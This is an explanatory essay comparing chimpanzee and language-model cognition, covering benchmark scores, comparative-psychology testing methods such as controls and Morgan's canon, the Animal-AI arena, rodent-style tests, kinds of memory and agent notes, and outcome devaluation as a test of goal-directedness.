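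OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores that are uneven in roughly this way. Astra gets 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 59.3 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 41.4 on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The page gives no human scores for the last two, so these results don't show that Astra is worse than people. The weak scores are also improving quickly. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1 on AutomationBench.

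Sol shows why it's hard to place a model on the line. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but it did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software didn't keep the model's reasoning as it played. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with that software, but Sol completed all six once OpenAI changed the settings. It's hard to imagine a mathematician who could prove the conjecture but couldn't remember their reasoning from one move of a puzzle to the next.

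Sol has also overcome a weakness of earlier models. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* cited the hundreds of hours Gemini spent on a Pokémon game as an example of how strange AI was. By July 2026, OpenAI was listing a Pokémon game among Sol's successes. Such weaknesses may not last, but they show that AI progress has not followed the human order.

### A curve without a unit

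Astra's place on a graph of intelligence depends on which index the graph uses. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares two indices that each combine many tests. Epoch AI's index gave Astra 169 points, which put it clearly in first place. The index from Artificial Analysis, another testing organisation, gave it 61, the same as OpenAI's earlier model Sol and below the 66 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

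The shape of a curve means even less if its vertical axis only records order. Suppose a company releases a better model every year. If someone scores the first four 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep the same order but make progress look like it's accelerating, and scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 would make it look like it's slowing towards a limit. Because the shape depends on which scores were chosen, a forecaster can't extend the line to predict when AI will reach the next rung.

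A forecaster can still use the dates on which AI reached particular human levels at particular tasks. AI took 19 years to go from strong club player to world champion in chess, and about three to go from school arithmetic to a Millennium problem in mathematics. These intervals are in years, so they don't depend on anyone's scale of intelligence. They suggest that AI can now cross the human range within a few years in a subject where answers can be checked. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, though, and developers spent vastly more on language models than anyone had spent on chess.

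Even a curve with a proper unit may not apply to work other than the tasks used to draw it. Forecasters often track the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of this length with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. These results fit the explanation based on weaknesses, since real projects are messier than benchmarks and give a model more chances to run into whatever it does worst.

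## How to compare a machine with a chimpanzee fairly

Even when a chimpanzee and an AI can attempt the same task, their results are hard to interpret. Comparative psychologists have worked on this problem for over a century, because animals can't explain how they solved a puzzle. A language model can offer an explanation, but it has learned from text how people describe their thinking, so it could produce a plausible one whether or not it was true.

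Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, think AI researchers should borrow psychologists' methods to avoid both crediting a subject with an ability it lacks and missing one it has. Mitchell gives similar advice in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which groups AI with babies and animals as a kind of "alien intelligence".

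### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, said or wrote out a sum, and Hans tapped the answer with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer, and others whom Hans couldn't see. Hans got nearly everything wrong. Earlier questioners had unknowingly tensed as they watched the hoof and relaxed when it reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when they relaxed.

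Pfungst's tests were control conditions, which repeat an experiment without the suspected cue. When researchers hide food under cups, for example, an ape might smell the food, so they check how often it chooses correctly when it hasn't seen where the food went.

Chatbots can pick up cues from people too. Suppose a user asks a four-option question and writes "Are you sure?" after each wrong answer. A model that tries a new option each time will be right within four attempts, even if it knows nothing about the subject. A fair tester would question right answers as often as wrong ones. They could also show the model the four options without the question. If it still did better than chance, the wording of the options must be giving the answer away.

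Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compare Hans to image-recognition networks that can misidentify a photograph after tiny changes to it, and conclude that the networks rely on superficial features. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a more favourable conclusion from the same research. Both conclusions can be right, because the networks use different patterns from the ones people use, but those patterns still work on new photographs. Hans's method worked only when he could see someone who knew the answer.

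### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can explain its behaviour. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony push his head through the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, and then slowly get quicker at it over the following weeks. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

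Morgan's canon assumes that mental processes form a scale from lower to higher. Researchers can avoid this assumption by listing the rival explanations and finding a case where they predict different behaviour.

Tests of transitive inference show how this works. An animal learns from separate pairs that food is under A rather than B, B rather than C, C rather than D, and D rather than E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. An animal that has worked out the order should choose B. Offering A and E would prove little, because A always had food and E never did. Even choosing B isn't conclusive, since B may have become attractive just by appearing next to A.

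*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) applies five principles from animal research to language models, using transitive inference as its case study. In transitive inference, the subject learns that A ranks above B and B above C, and must infer that A ranks above C. Anyone adapting the task for a model should replace the letters with meaningless names in a random order, because otherwise the model could answer from alphabetical order.

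It's harder to say which explanation is simpler for AI, because memorising answers can take more storage than calculating them. A table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10^40 entries, so a model that reliably adds such numbers must be using some procedure. But if a test has only ten questions and they are all on the internet, memorisation is a much better explanation.

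### Performance and competence

Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to reveal. A tired person who makes a grammatical mistake, for example, still knows the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction. He suggested giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to suit each.

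For example, image-recognition networks confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people. But the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between the network's label and another one, people usually chose the network's.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe a similar mistake about dogs. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Several other tasks now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

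Language models had a comparable problem with adding long numbers. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a long number may be cut into groups of three digits from the left. 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 765432 becomes 765 and 432, so their thousands don't line up. Cutting both numbers from the right fixes the alignment, and it greatly improved some models' arithmetic.

Tests that compare chimpanzees with AI can be unfair to either. A chimpanzee may fail a test of memory or reasoning because it lacks language or motivation, which unfairly favours AI. The chimpanzee has the unfair advantage when a language model fails for lack of eyes or hands.

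A fair comparison matches the side demands, meaning everything a task requires apart from the ability being tested. An experimenter can train a chimpanzee on an easy version first and check that it wants the reward. A model can be given a description of the scene in words, but the description may remove some of the difficulty. If the text includes the sentence "The grape is under the left cup", a model can reread it, while a chimpanzee has to notice where the grape went and remember it.

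### Tests in the training text

Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model may also have learned the right answer to a famous test from its training text, which includes papers, textbooks and news stories about animal experiments. It could then pass without having the ability the test measures.

Testers can change the surface details of a task. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. Language models have biases in the familiar version of the game, so the researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z and kept the payoffs the same.

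New names may not be enough if a model recognises the structure of a task. A stronger remedy is to change the task so that the published answer is wrong. In the Leipzig test with the shaken cups, for instance, silence from one cup meant that the food was in the other. If the food were a piece of sponge, the ape could learn nothing from silence. A model that still confidently chose the other cup would probably be repeating the answer it had read.

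Changing a task can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation, as it did for the people who took Raven's matrices with symbols in place of pictures. It therefore helps to test people or animals on the new version too. If only the model does worse, its original success is more likely to have come from memorisation, though the new format may also be harder for the model.

### The Animal-AI arena

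The most thorough attempt to give animal tests to machines is Animal-AI, a simulated arena. Beyret and colleagues designed it so that researchers could set up an experiment much as they would for an animal (*The Animal-AI Environment*, 2019). The AI controls a ball in a walled square 40 times as wide as the ball. It sees the scene from the ball's position and can sense its own speed. Green and yellow balls are food. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the round. The AI also loses points over time, which rewards speed.

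Walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks stand in for laboratory equipment. In one tool-use task, pushing one block from the right knocks the food into a red zone, but pushing another from the left gets the food out safely.

For the Animal-AI Olympics in 2019, the organisers adapted 300 tasks, nearly all from research on animals, and made three versions of each. Developers could train their AIs with the objects used in the tests but couldn't see the tests themselves. They submitted more than 60 entries, mostly neural networks that learn from rewards by trial and error.

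*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) then compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's AIs on 40 of the tasks, leaving out any child or AI that couldn't manage basic navigation. The children played at home with the arrow keys. On average they earned 61 per cent of the available points, and the AIs earned 34 per cent. The table shows how often a randomly chosen AI would outscore a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half.

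| Level | What it tests | Chance that the AI outscores the child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reaching food in the open | 35% |
| 2 | Choosing the better reward | 43% |
| 3 | Getting around obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Working out where food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Earlier tasks in new colours | 10% |
| 7 | Earlier tasks with the lights going out | 19% |
| 8 | Finding food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
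| 9 | Comparing numbers of rewards | 14% |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25% |

The AIs were close to the children only on the first two levels. The figure for tools is relatively high because both groups did badly.

Some of the AIs' successes seem to have depended on shortcuts. Their scores on a simple navigation task changed sharply when the walls and floor were an unusual colour, which should not matter to anyone who knows how to reach food. The competition's winner, Trrrrr, passed one maze but failed a very similar one in which it and the food had swapped places. Its developers had rewarded it for moving upwards during training, so it sought out ramps, yet it failed both level 3 tasks that needed them.

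The children's scores weren't a pure measure of their abilities either. Differences in their scores had more to do with experience of video games than with age. The children also had twice as long as the AIs for each task, to allow for slower reactions.

Testing children was a useful check on the standard. Researchers often assume that if an animal can do a task, people will find it easy. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this exaggeration "anthropofabulation". Some crows bend wire into hooks, for instance, but children don't reliably think of doing so until they are about eight to ten. Each of the 40 tasks in the arena was solved by at least six children, so none was impossible, but the average child still scored below the average pass mark.

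Newer methods did not necessarily do better. A later paper with the same main title, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025), tested two standard learning programs after training them on one version of every task. The better one, Dreamer-v3, would have come 25th in the competition, two places above a set of hand-written rules. The other would have come 61st out of 64, one place below a program that moved at random.

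None of these studies put a chimpanzee in the arena, though it may be possible. In 2022 Matthias Allritz and colleagues reported that chimpanzees could find hidden fruit in a virtual environment.

### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model saw an image of the arena and wrote a short command to move forwards or backwards or turn by some angle. The software carried out the command and sent back one new image. The model could also write its reasoning, and it had up to 30 turns per task. Each model tried every task three times.

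The models solved some tasks on the first two levels but only occasionally succeeded on later ones. The children did better on every level, and no model beat the ten best competition AIs on any level. The researchers tried showing the models a worked example of a simpler task on only the first three levels, where it made no clear difference.

It's hard to tell how much of this was a lack of physical common sense. A model that turned right around got no image of what it had turned past, so it could miss food at its side. Models often aimed almost correctly but rolled just past the food. If a model can't hit a ball in plain view, its failure to find one behind a wall is weak evidence about whether it can keep track of a hidden ball. The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models started afresh each time because longer sessions cost too much.

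The instructions helped the models in other ways, by explaining which objects were dangerous and telling the models to collect bigger balls first, which gives away part of what level 2 tests. Children had a two-minute video and some practice rounds. A fairer comparison might have children type the same commands and see one still image after each, as Firestone's approach suggests.

### Rodent tests for newer models

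Those three models are now far behind the best ones. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, presented at a 2025 conference, also found that models scored close to chance on several classic animal tests. By 2026, the results on one set of rodent tasks looked very different.

Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, turned nine rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. A model could move forwards, turn or stay still, and had to discover the goal from rewards and penalties. These were the average success rates:

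| Subject | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rodents (estimated) | 78.9% |
| Best open-weight model tested (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

This doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is cleverer than a rat, because the rodents never took these tests. Bugaud estimated their scores from published learning curves, which recorded other measures, such as how far a mouse swam before finding a platform. The rodent figures also describe animals that had already had several training sessions.

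The models' scores are somewhat inflated too. Each model saw every task in three formats, and only its best score counted. The leading models had only ten attempts per format, so luck affects which score is best. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success in every format would score about 63 per cent on average. Bugaud reports that using one fixed format lowers the totals by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, a range that includes the rodents' score.

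Some tasks stopped testing the original ability when they were converted to text. In the Morris water maze, a mouse must learn where a platform is hidden underwater, but in the text version a symbol marks the platform, so a simple route-finding program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time. Bugaud didn't tell the models which experiment they were in, but a model trained on text about rodent research might still recognise a maze with eight arms.

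The average also obscures a weakness in the shuttle box, where a signal warns the animal to move to the other side before a shock. Rats avoid the shock about 70 per cent of the time, while most of the leading models did so only 10 to 40 per cent of the time. A much smaller open-weight model reached 95 per cent. One model's results ranged from 20 to 57 per cent depending on the setup, including how many past moves it could see and how many it had to plan at once. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as measuring the model and its interface together.

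### People and models in the same experiments

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues), released in September 2026, compares models with people on a much larger scale, using 258 experiments from 100 papers converted into a common format. Each experiment's file produces both a web page for human participants and a prompt for a model, so the two get closely matched instructions, pictures and answer options. The researchers repeated 15 experiments with new people to check that the conversion had worked.

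Researchers measured how closely the answers of 50 models followed people's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between one half of the human participants and the other was 0.93 for experiments using text, 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video. The best models reached 0.59, 0.58 and 0.43. Newer and larger models did better, but they improved more slowly here than on tests of mathematics and coding.

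These scores measure how closely a model resembles people, not how able it is. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to an accident. On questions that people tend to get wrong, a model that answers correctly will score lower. CogGym's matching of instructions would help with comparisons with chimpanzees, but most of its questions would not, because they depend on language.

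### A checklist

A comparison of a chimpanzee with a language model on any ability should cover five points. The last column applies them to keeping track of hidden food.

| Point | What to establish | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational definition | Which behaviour would count as having the ability | Going to where the food must be after it moves out of sight |
| Test | Whether both subjects can attempt the task, and whether either has met it before | Real cups for the chimpanzee, and an unpublished layout of the Animal-AI arena for the model |
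| Controls | What else could produce a success or a failure | Can the chimpanzee smell the food? Can the model reach food in plain view? |
| Result for each side | The scores, with the number of subjects, the date and the model's setup | Herrmann's 106 chimpanzees were right 64 per cent of the time; the three models of 2024, using typed commands, succeeded only occasionally |
| What stays incomparable | Which differences remain after matching the tasks | The chimpanzees watched the food move, while the models saw one still image after each command |

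## Memory

Memory covers several abilities, and an animal can be good at one and poor at another. *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test* reports that these small monkeys remembered a place very well after one trial but did poorly on a classical memory task. A comparison of chimpanzees with AI therefore has to consider at least four kinds of memory separately.

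- Brief visual memory holds an image for a moment after it disappears.
- Working memory holds a few items while someone uses them, as in mental arithmetic. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the items last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Psychologists first put the human limit at about seven items and later at about four.
- Memory for events and places can last for years.
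- Lasting learning covers facts and skills, such as the order of the numerals or how to crack a nut.

### Ayumu and the numerals

The best-known claim that chimpanzees beat people at a mental task comes from a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a touch screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, then white squares covered them. The subject had to touch the squares in the numerical order of what they hid. Random touching would succeed about once in 120 trials. Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown* reports that university students were right about 80 per cent of the time at 650 milliseconds but about 40 per cent at 210. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, scored close to 80 per cent at both.

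Ayumu had practised for many sessions before the researchers measured his final performance, and the people had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave practice to two people, who then matched Ayumu's 79 per cent at 210 milliseconds. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson later trained two students, who reached 90 per cent. Two people who can do the task are enough to refute the claim that people can't, even though the sample is tiny. The original claim has still spread widely. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrects a 2012 blog post that repeated it two years after Cook and Wilson's results.

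At a conference in 2013, Matsuzawa showed a video of Ayumu remembering nine numerals and told the audience that "nobody can do it", according to Main, in *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans*. In *Primate Memory* (2021), he accepts that people improve with practice but still maintains that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. That task differs from the flashed-numeral task because the numerals stay visible until the subject touches the first one. Trained people could equal Ayumu on five flashed numerals and still be slower on nine, but the essay gives no scores for trained people. *Primate Memory* also reports that Ayumu's mother, Ai, did only about as well on the flashed numerals as students trying them for the first time, so even a real advantage would belong to some young chimpanzees, not the whole species.

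It's also unclear which kind of memory Ayumu was using. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, argue that a camera-like image would explain his performance without any working memory. One of their reasons is that he lost the ability when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, but the scores in Science News Explores conflict with that. Matsuzawa describes a trial in which a noise distracted Ayumu, who turned back to the screen ten seconds later and touched the squares in the right order. A fading visual image would not last that long, though this happened only once.

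### How much a chimpanzee can hold in mind

Read and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee's working memory holds two items, give or take one, compared with about seven for a person. They base this partly on a reanalysis of an earlier test of the chimpanzee Ai. She saw five numerals, and when she touched the lowest, white squares covered the other four. She got the whole order right in 13 of 20 trials (65 per cent), and the original researchers credited her with a memory span of five. But she could see the first numeral as she touched it, and the last square was the only one left, so she needed to remember at most three positions. An ape that remembered only two would have to guess between the last two squares and would be right half the time. It would still get 13 or more trials right in about 13 per cent of such tests.

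Ai's score is therefore compatible with a memory of two positions, but 20 trials are too few to rule out a larger memory. An ape that remembered three positions on half the trials and two on the rest would be right 75 per cent of the time on average, and would score 13 or lower in about 21 per cent of 20-trial tests.

Read and colleagues also cite wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea, where about a quarter never learn to crack nuts, which takes a stone anvil, a nut and a stone hammer. Some of those that fail put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist, while others leave the nut on the ground and hit it with a stone. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, where tree roots serve as anvils, every chimpanzee learns. Read and colleagues suggest that the Bossou chimpanzees that fail can keep only two objects in mind, and that a root doesn't have to be kept in mind because it's always there. Another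 possible explanation is that chimpanzees seem to have a limited age window for learning the skill, and one that missed the window would fail however much it could hold in mind.

A test with boxes gave more favourable results. *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction* describes 13 zoo chimpanzees searching containers for food, a task that required them to avoid containers they had already emptied. According to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

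Read and colleagues object that the researchers compared the best chimpanzees with average children. They estimated how the whole group of chimpanzees would have done with six boxes. When only the boxes' appearance could help, the chimpanzees, excluding one exceptional animal, would have opened 3.4 boxes on average before making a mistake, against 4.0 for seven-year-olds. When position could help too, the chimpanzees' average was 5.5 and the children's 5.3. Read and colleagues admit that their method probably overestimates the chimpanzees, and they put them at the level of four- or five-year-olds overall. Still, their figures suggest that how chimpanzees compare with children depends on whether the chimpanzees can use position, which they remember well.

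### Fruit trees, films and old companions

Wild chimpanzees need a good memory for places because many rainforest trees don't fruit every year. Janmaat, Ban and Boesch (2013), in *Chimpanzees use long-term spatial memory to monitor large fruit trees*, followed five females in the Taï forest for 275 full days. The females often checked trees that turned out to have no fruit, so smell can't have drawn them there. They came across most of these trees along the way but walked fairly straight to 13 per cent of them and then changed direction. The researchers used the sizes and positions of 15,876 possible food trees to confirm that the females were more likely to make a special trip to a large tree.

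Janmaat and colleagues watched one of the females over three consecutive years. She was more likely to check trees that had carried more fruit and where she had fed often, which suggests that she remembered them from earlier seasons. Some trees go up to three years between crops, so a chimpanzee would need to remember them for that long to monitor them well, but nobody has measured how long she remembered any one tree.

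Such memories can form quickly. In *Chimpanzees form long-term memories for food locations after limited exposure* (2014), chimpanzees that had found food in a place once or twice remembered the place a day later and three months later. Kano and Hirata (2015), in *Great apes make anticipatory looks based on long-term memory of single events*, showed six chimpanzees and six bonobos a half-minute film in which a person in a King Kong costume burst out of one of two identical doors. When the apes saw the film again the next day, they looked towards the correct door before it opened. In a second film, an actor grabbed one of two objects as a weapon. The researchers swapped the objects' positions for the second viewing, and the apes looked at the right object in its new place. One viewing was enough for the apes to remember what had happened as well as where, though only nine of the 12 gave usable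 results for each film.

*Memory for Distant Past Events in Chimpanzees and Orangutans* (Martin-Ordas, Berntsen and Call, 2013) tested a much longer delay. Apes that had searched for a hidden tool four times faced the same set-up again three years later. ScienceNordic reports that all but one found the tool, while none of eight apes without that experience knew what to do. The familiar surroundings prompted the memory, so the result doesn't show that apes reminisce. Josep Call told National Geographic that apes share some elements of human autobiographical memory but declined to say that they have memories "just like we do". In another experiment, *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, the animals found rewards by associating them with locations, but didn't combine what was hidden with where and when.

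The longest ape memories on record are of other apes. Lewis, Wessling and colleagues (2023), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees remember familiar conspecifics for decades*, showed 26 apes pairs of photographs, one of a former groupmate and one of a stranger, for three seconds at a time. The apes looked at the groupmate about a quarter of a second longer, or 11 to 14 per cent, and among unrelated animals this preference didn't measurably weaken over separations of up to nine and a half years. Louise, a bonobo, looked longer at her sister and nephew, whom she hadn't seen for more than 26 years. But only the apes at one Japanese sanctuary, including Louise, showed a clear preference. They had more experience of such experiments and fewer distractions than the apes in European zoos.

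Chimpanzees learn symbols far more slowly. Ai needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, and two other young chimpanzees needed 83 and 104. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, later taught Ai, Ayumu and four others to order the numerals 1 to 19. Ai and Ayumu came to the test booths on 630 days over three years and eight months, usually for several sessions of 50 trials. Ai was in her mid-thirties by then, so chimpanzees can keep learning well into adulthood.

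### Where a language model holds information

A language model can use information from its weights, its context window and external notes.

The weights hold what the model learned in training, including facts, languages and skills such as programming. They normally stay fixed once the developer releases the model, so conversations with users don't change them.

The context window is the text a model can take in at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Developers measure it in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists windows of 512 tokens in 2017, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 million for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026. The contents are lost when the session ends. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that doubling the window's length in a standard design roughly quadruples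 the computing the model needs, and that details from the middle of a long text tend to lose their influence.

External notes are files or databases that software keeps between sessions. They can last indefinitely and grow to almost any size, but they help only if someone or something writes down the right information and later puts it back in the context window.

A user might mention a peanut allergy on Monday and ask for a recipe in a new session on Friday. The model's weights contain a lot of information about peanut allergies, but no record that this user has one. The model can take the allergy into account only if the software saved a note on Monday and supplies it on Friday.

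Notes and summaries can also replace part of a long context. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that models that frequently condensed their context lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks.

### Interference and long texts

Language models make some of the same working-memory errors as people, even though the whole text stays in their context window. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters on the N-back test, in which the subject sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item N places earlier. The models got worse as N increased, and they often wrongly accepted an item that had appeared one place too early or too late. When they missed a match, the parts of the network doing the task had usually found the right item, but competing items corrupted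 the answer. These models are small by current standards, so the cause may be different in the largest ones.

Interference affects larger models too. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters on information that had changed repeatedly. For example, if someone moves a meeting many times in one conversation, a model may give an old time instead of the latest. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the amount of interference, so going from 10 old times to 100 would lower accuracy by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. Accuracy fell even when the text was well within the model's context window. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found another human weakness in language models, false memories of words that fit a list but were not on it. A person who has read "bed", "tired" and "dream" may be sure that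 "sleep" was there too.

Models also score lower as the text gets longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss among 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most models invented more answers. In *CorpusQA* (2026), where questions required analysis across a large collection of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 per cent with 128,000 tokens and 51 per cent with a million. Newer models seem steadier. In *ATLAS* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points over the same range, though other models dropped sharply.

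A model's performance on long texts also depends on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on long inputs, but all did much worse when the questions became harder. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Models with similar recall scores differed in how well they tracked changes or learned a pattern from the text, and both abilities got worse as the texts got longer. *LEAPS* didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

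### Learning after release

Developers can change a model's weights after release by training it on new material, but this can damage what it learned earlier. *CLaaS* (2026) reviews this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, and cites evidence that it gets worse as models grow. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another is to train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave most of the network unchanged. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that models trained with adapters forget less but also learn less.

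Most agents therefore learn on the job through notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, on 97 tasks without changing its weights.

| Notes available to Mistral Large | Average success | Solved on all four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| From experience | 10.3% | 3.1% |
| From instruction | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Written with Claude Sonnet | 28.9% | 9.3% |

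Notes from instruction almost tripled the average but didn't increase the number of tasks the model could solve every time. Solutions found through instruction were also less durable. Mistral Large kept 65 per cent of them, compared with 88 per cent of those it had found through experience.

Better models still have difficulty with this kind of learning. For the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 experts wrote five-level sequences of professional assignments, in which later levels build on what the agent learned earlier. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the sequences. An agent that fails one level can't attempt the next, so these figures reflect weak professional skills as well as weak learning.

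### The comparison, kind by kind

| Kind of memory | Chimpanzee | Language model | What stays incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief visual memory | Ayumu was right about 79% of the time with five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds | No clear equivalent | A picture either stays in the model's context or is gone |
| Working memory | Estimates run from about two items to more than seven in the best animal | Up to 2 million tokens, with more errors as similar items build up | The model can look back at the text |
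| Events and places | Food places three months after one or two exposures, and probably companions after many years | Nothing from an ended session unless software saved it | The chimpanzee needs no one to save its memories |
| Facts and skills | Slow with symbols, but still learning in adulthood | Enormous knowledge, normally fixed at release | The model learned from text, and the chimpanzee from its own life |

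The model stores far more knowledge than any chimpanzee. It can answer questions about contract law or organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no amount of training would teach an ape to do. The chimpanzee's advantage is that it keeps learning from experience. If it finds a new fig tree on Tuesday, it can go back on Wednesday, and twenty years later it can still learn where another tree is. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

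### Whether notes count as memory

An agent with good notes can also return to the fig tree, so the result depends partly on whether those notes count as its own memory.

The argument for counting an agent's notes as memory is that they serve the same purpose. If an agent reliably saves what it learns and consults it at the right time, an employer has no reason to care whether the information is in the weights or in a file. Read and colleagues reason similarly about people, treating the stone tools of early humans as an external resource for working memory. Excluding the notes would also mean testing a system that nobody uses, since developers build agents to work with notes.

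However, notes preserve only what someone thought worth writing down. The apes that watched the King Kong film had no reason to expect a second showing, yet they remembered the door. An agent that had summarised the film as "a man in a costume attacks someone" would have lost that detail. Mistral Large also did better with notes built by Claude Sonnet than with its own, which makes the notes look more like a textbook than a memory. Nobody can transfer one chimpanzee's knowledge of a forest to another in this way. But the fact that notes can be transferred is weak evidence against counting them as memory, because developers can also copy a model's weights, which are surely part of the model.

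Notes should count when testing what an agent can do at work, but not when testing whether the model itself has learned from experience. Testers can measure both by running the agent with its notes and then without them. They should also check who wrote the notes, because an agent that succeeds with a manual prepared by its developers has shown that it can read, but not that it can remember what happened to it.

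## Goal-directedness

A chimpanzee that walks straight to a fig tree may be going there for the figs, or it may just be following a route it has taken many times. If it has recently eaten so many figs that it doesn't want another, it should stay where it is if it had been walking for the figs, but set off as usual if it had been following a habit.

Psychologists who study animal learning call an action goal-directed if the animal stops doing it when the outcome loses its value, and changes what it does when the action no longer brings the outcome. People usually mean more than this when they say that someone has goals, so a comparison of chimpanzees with AI should ask separately whether the subject acts for the sake of outcomes, how long it can sustain a plan, and where its goals come from. A rat may act for outcomes without being able to plan for tomorrow, and an AI agent may carry out a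 week's work towards a goal that somebody else chose.

### Outcome devaluation

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical devaluation experiment:

1. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings a food pellet and that pulling a chain brings a sugar solution.
2. The experimenter lets the rat eat as many pellets as it likes, until it has had enough of them.
3. The rat gets the lever and the chain again, but neither of them now brings any food.
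4. The experimenter compares how often the rat presses and how often it pulls.

A rat that now presses the lever less must be combining its knowledge that the lever brings pellets with its lack of desire for them. The experimenter withholds food in the third step because otherwise the rat could press the lever, get an unwanted pellet and learn from that to stop.

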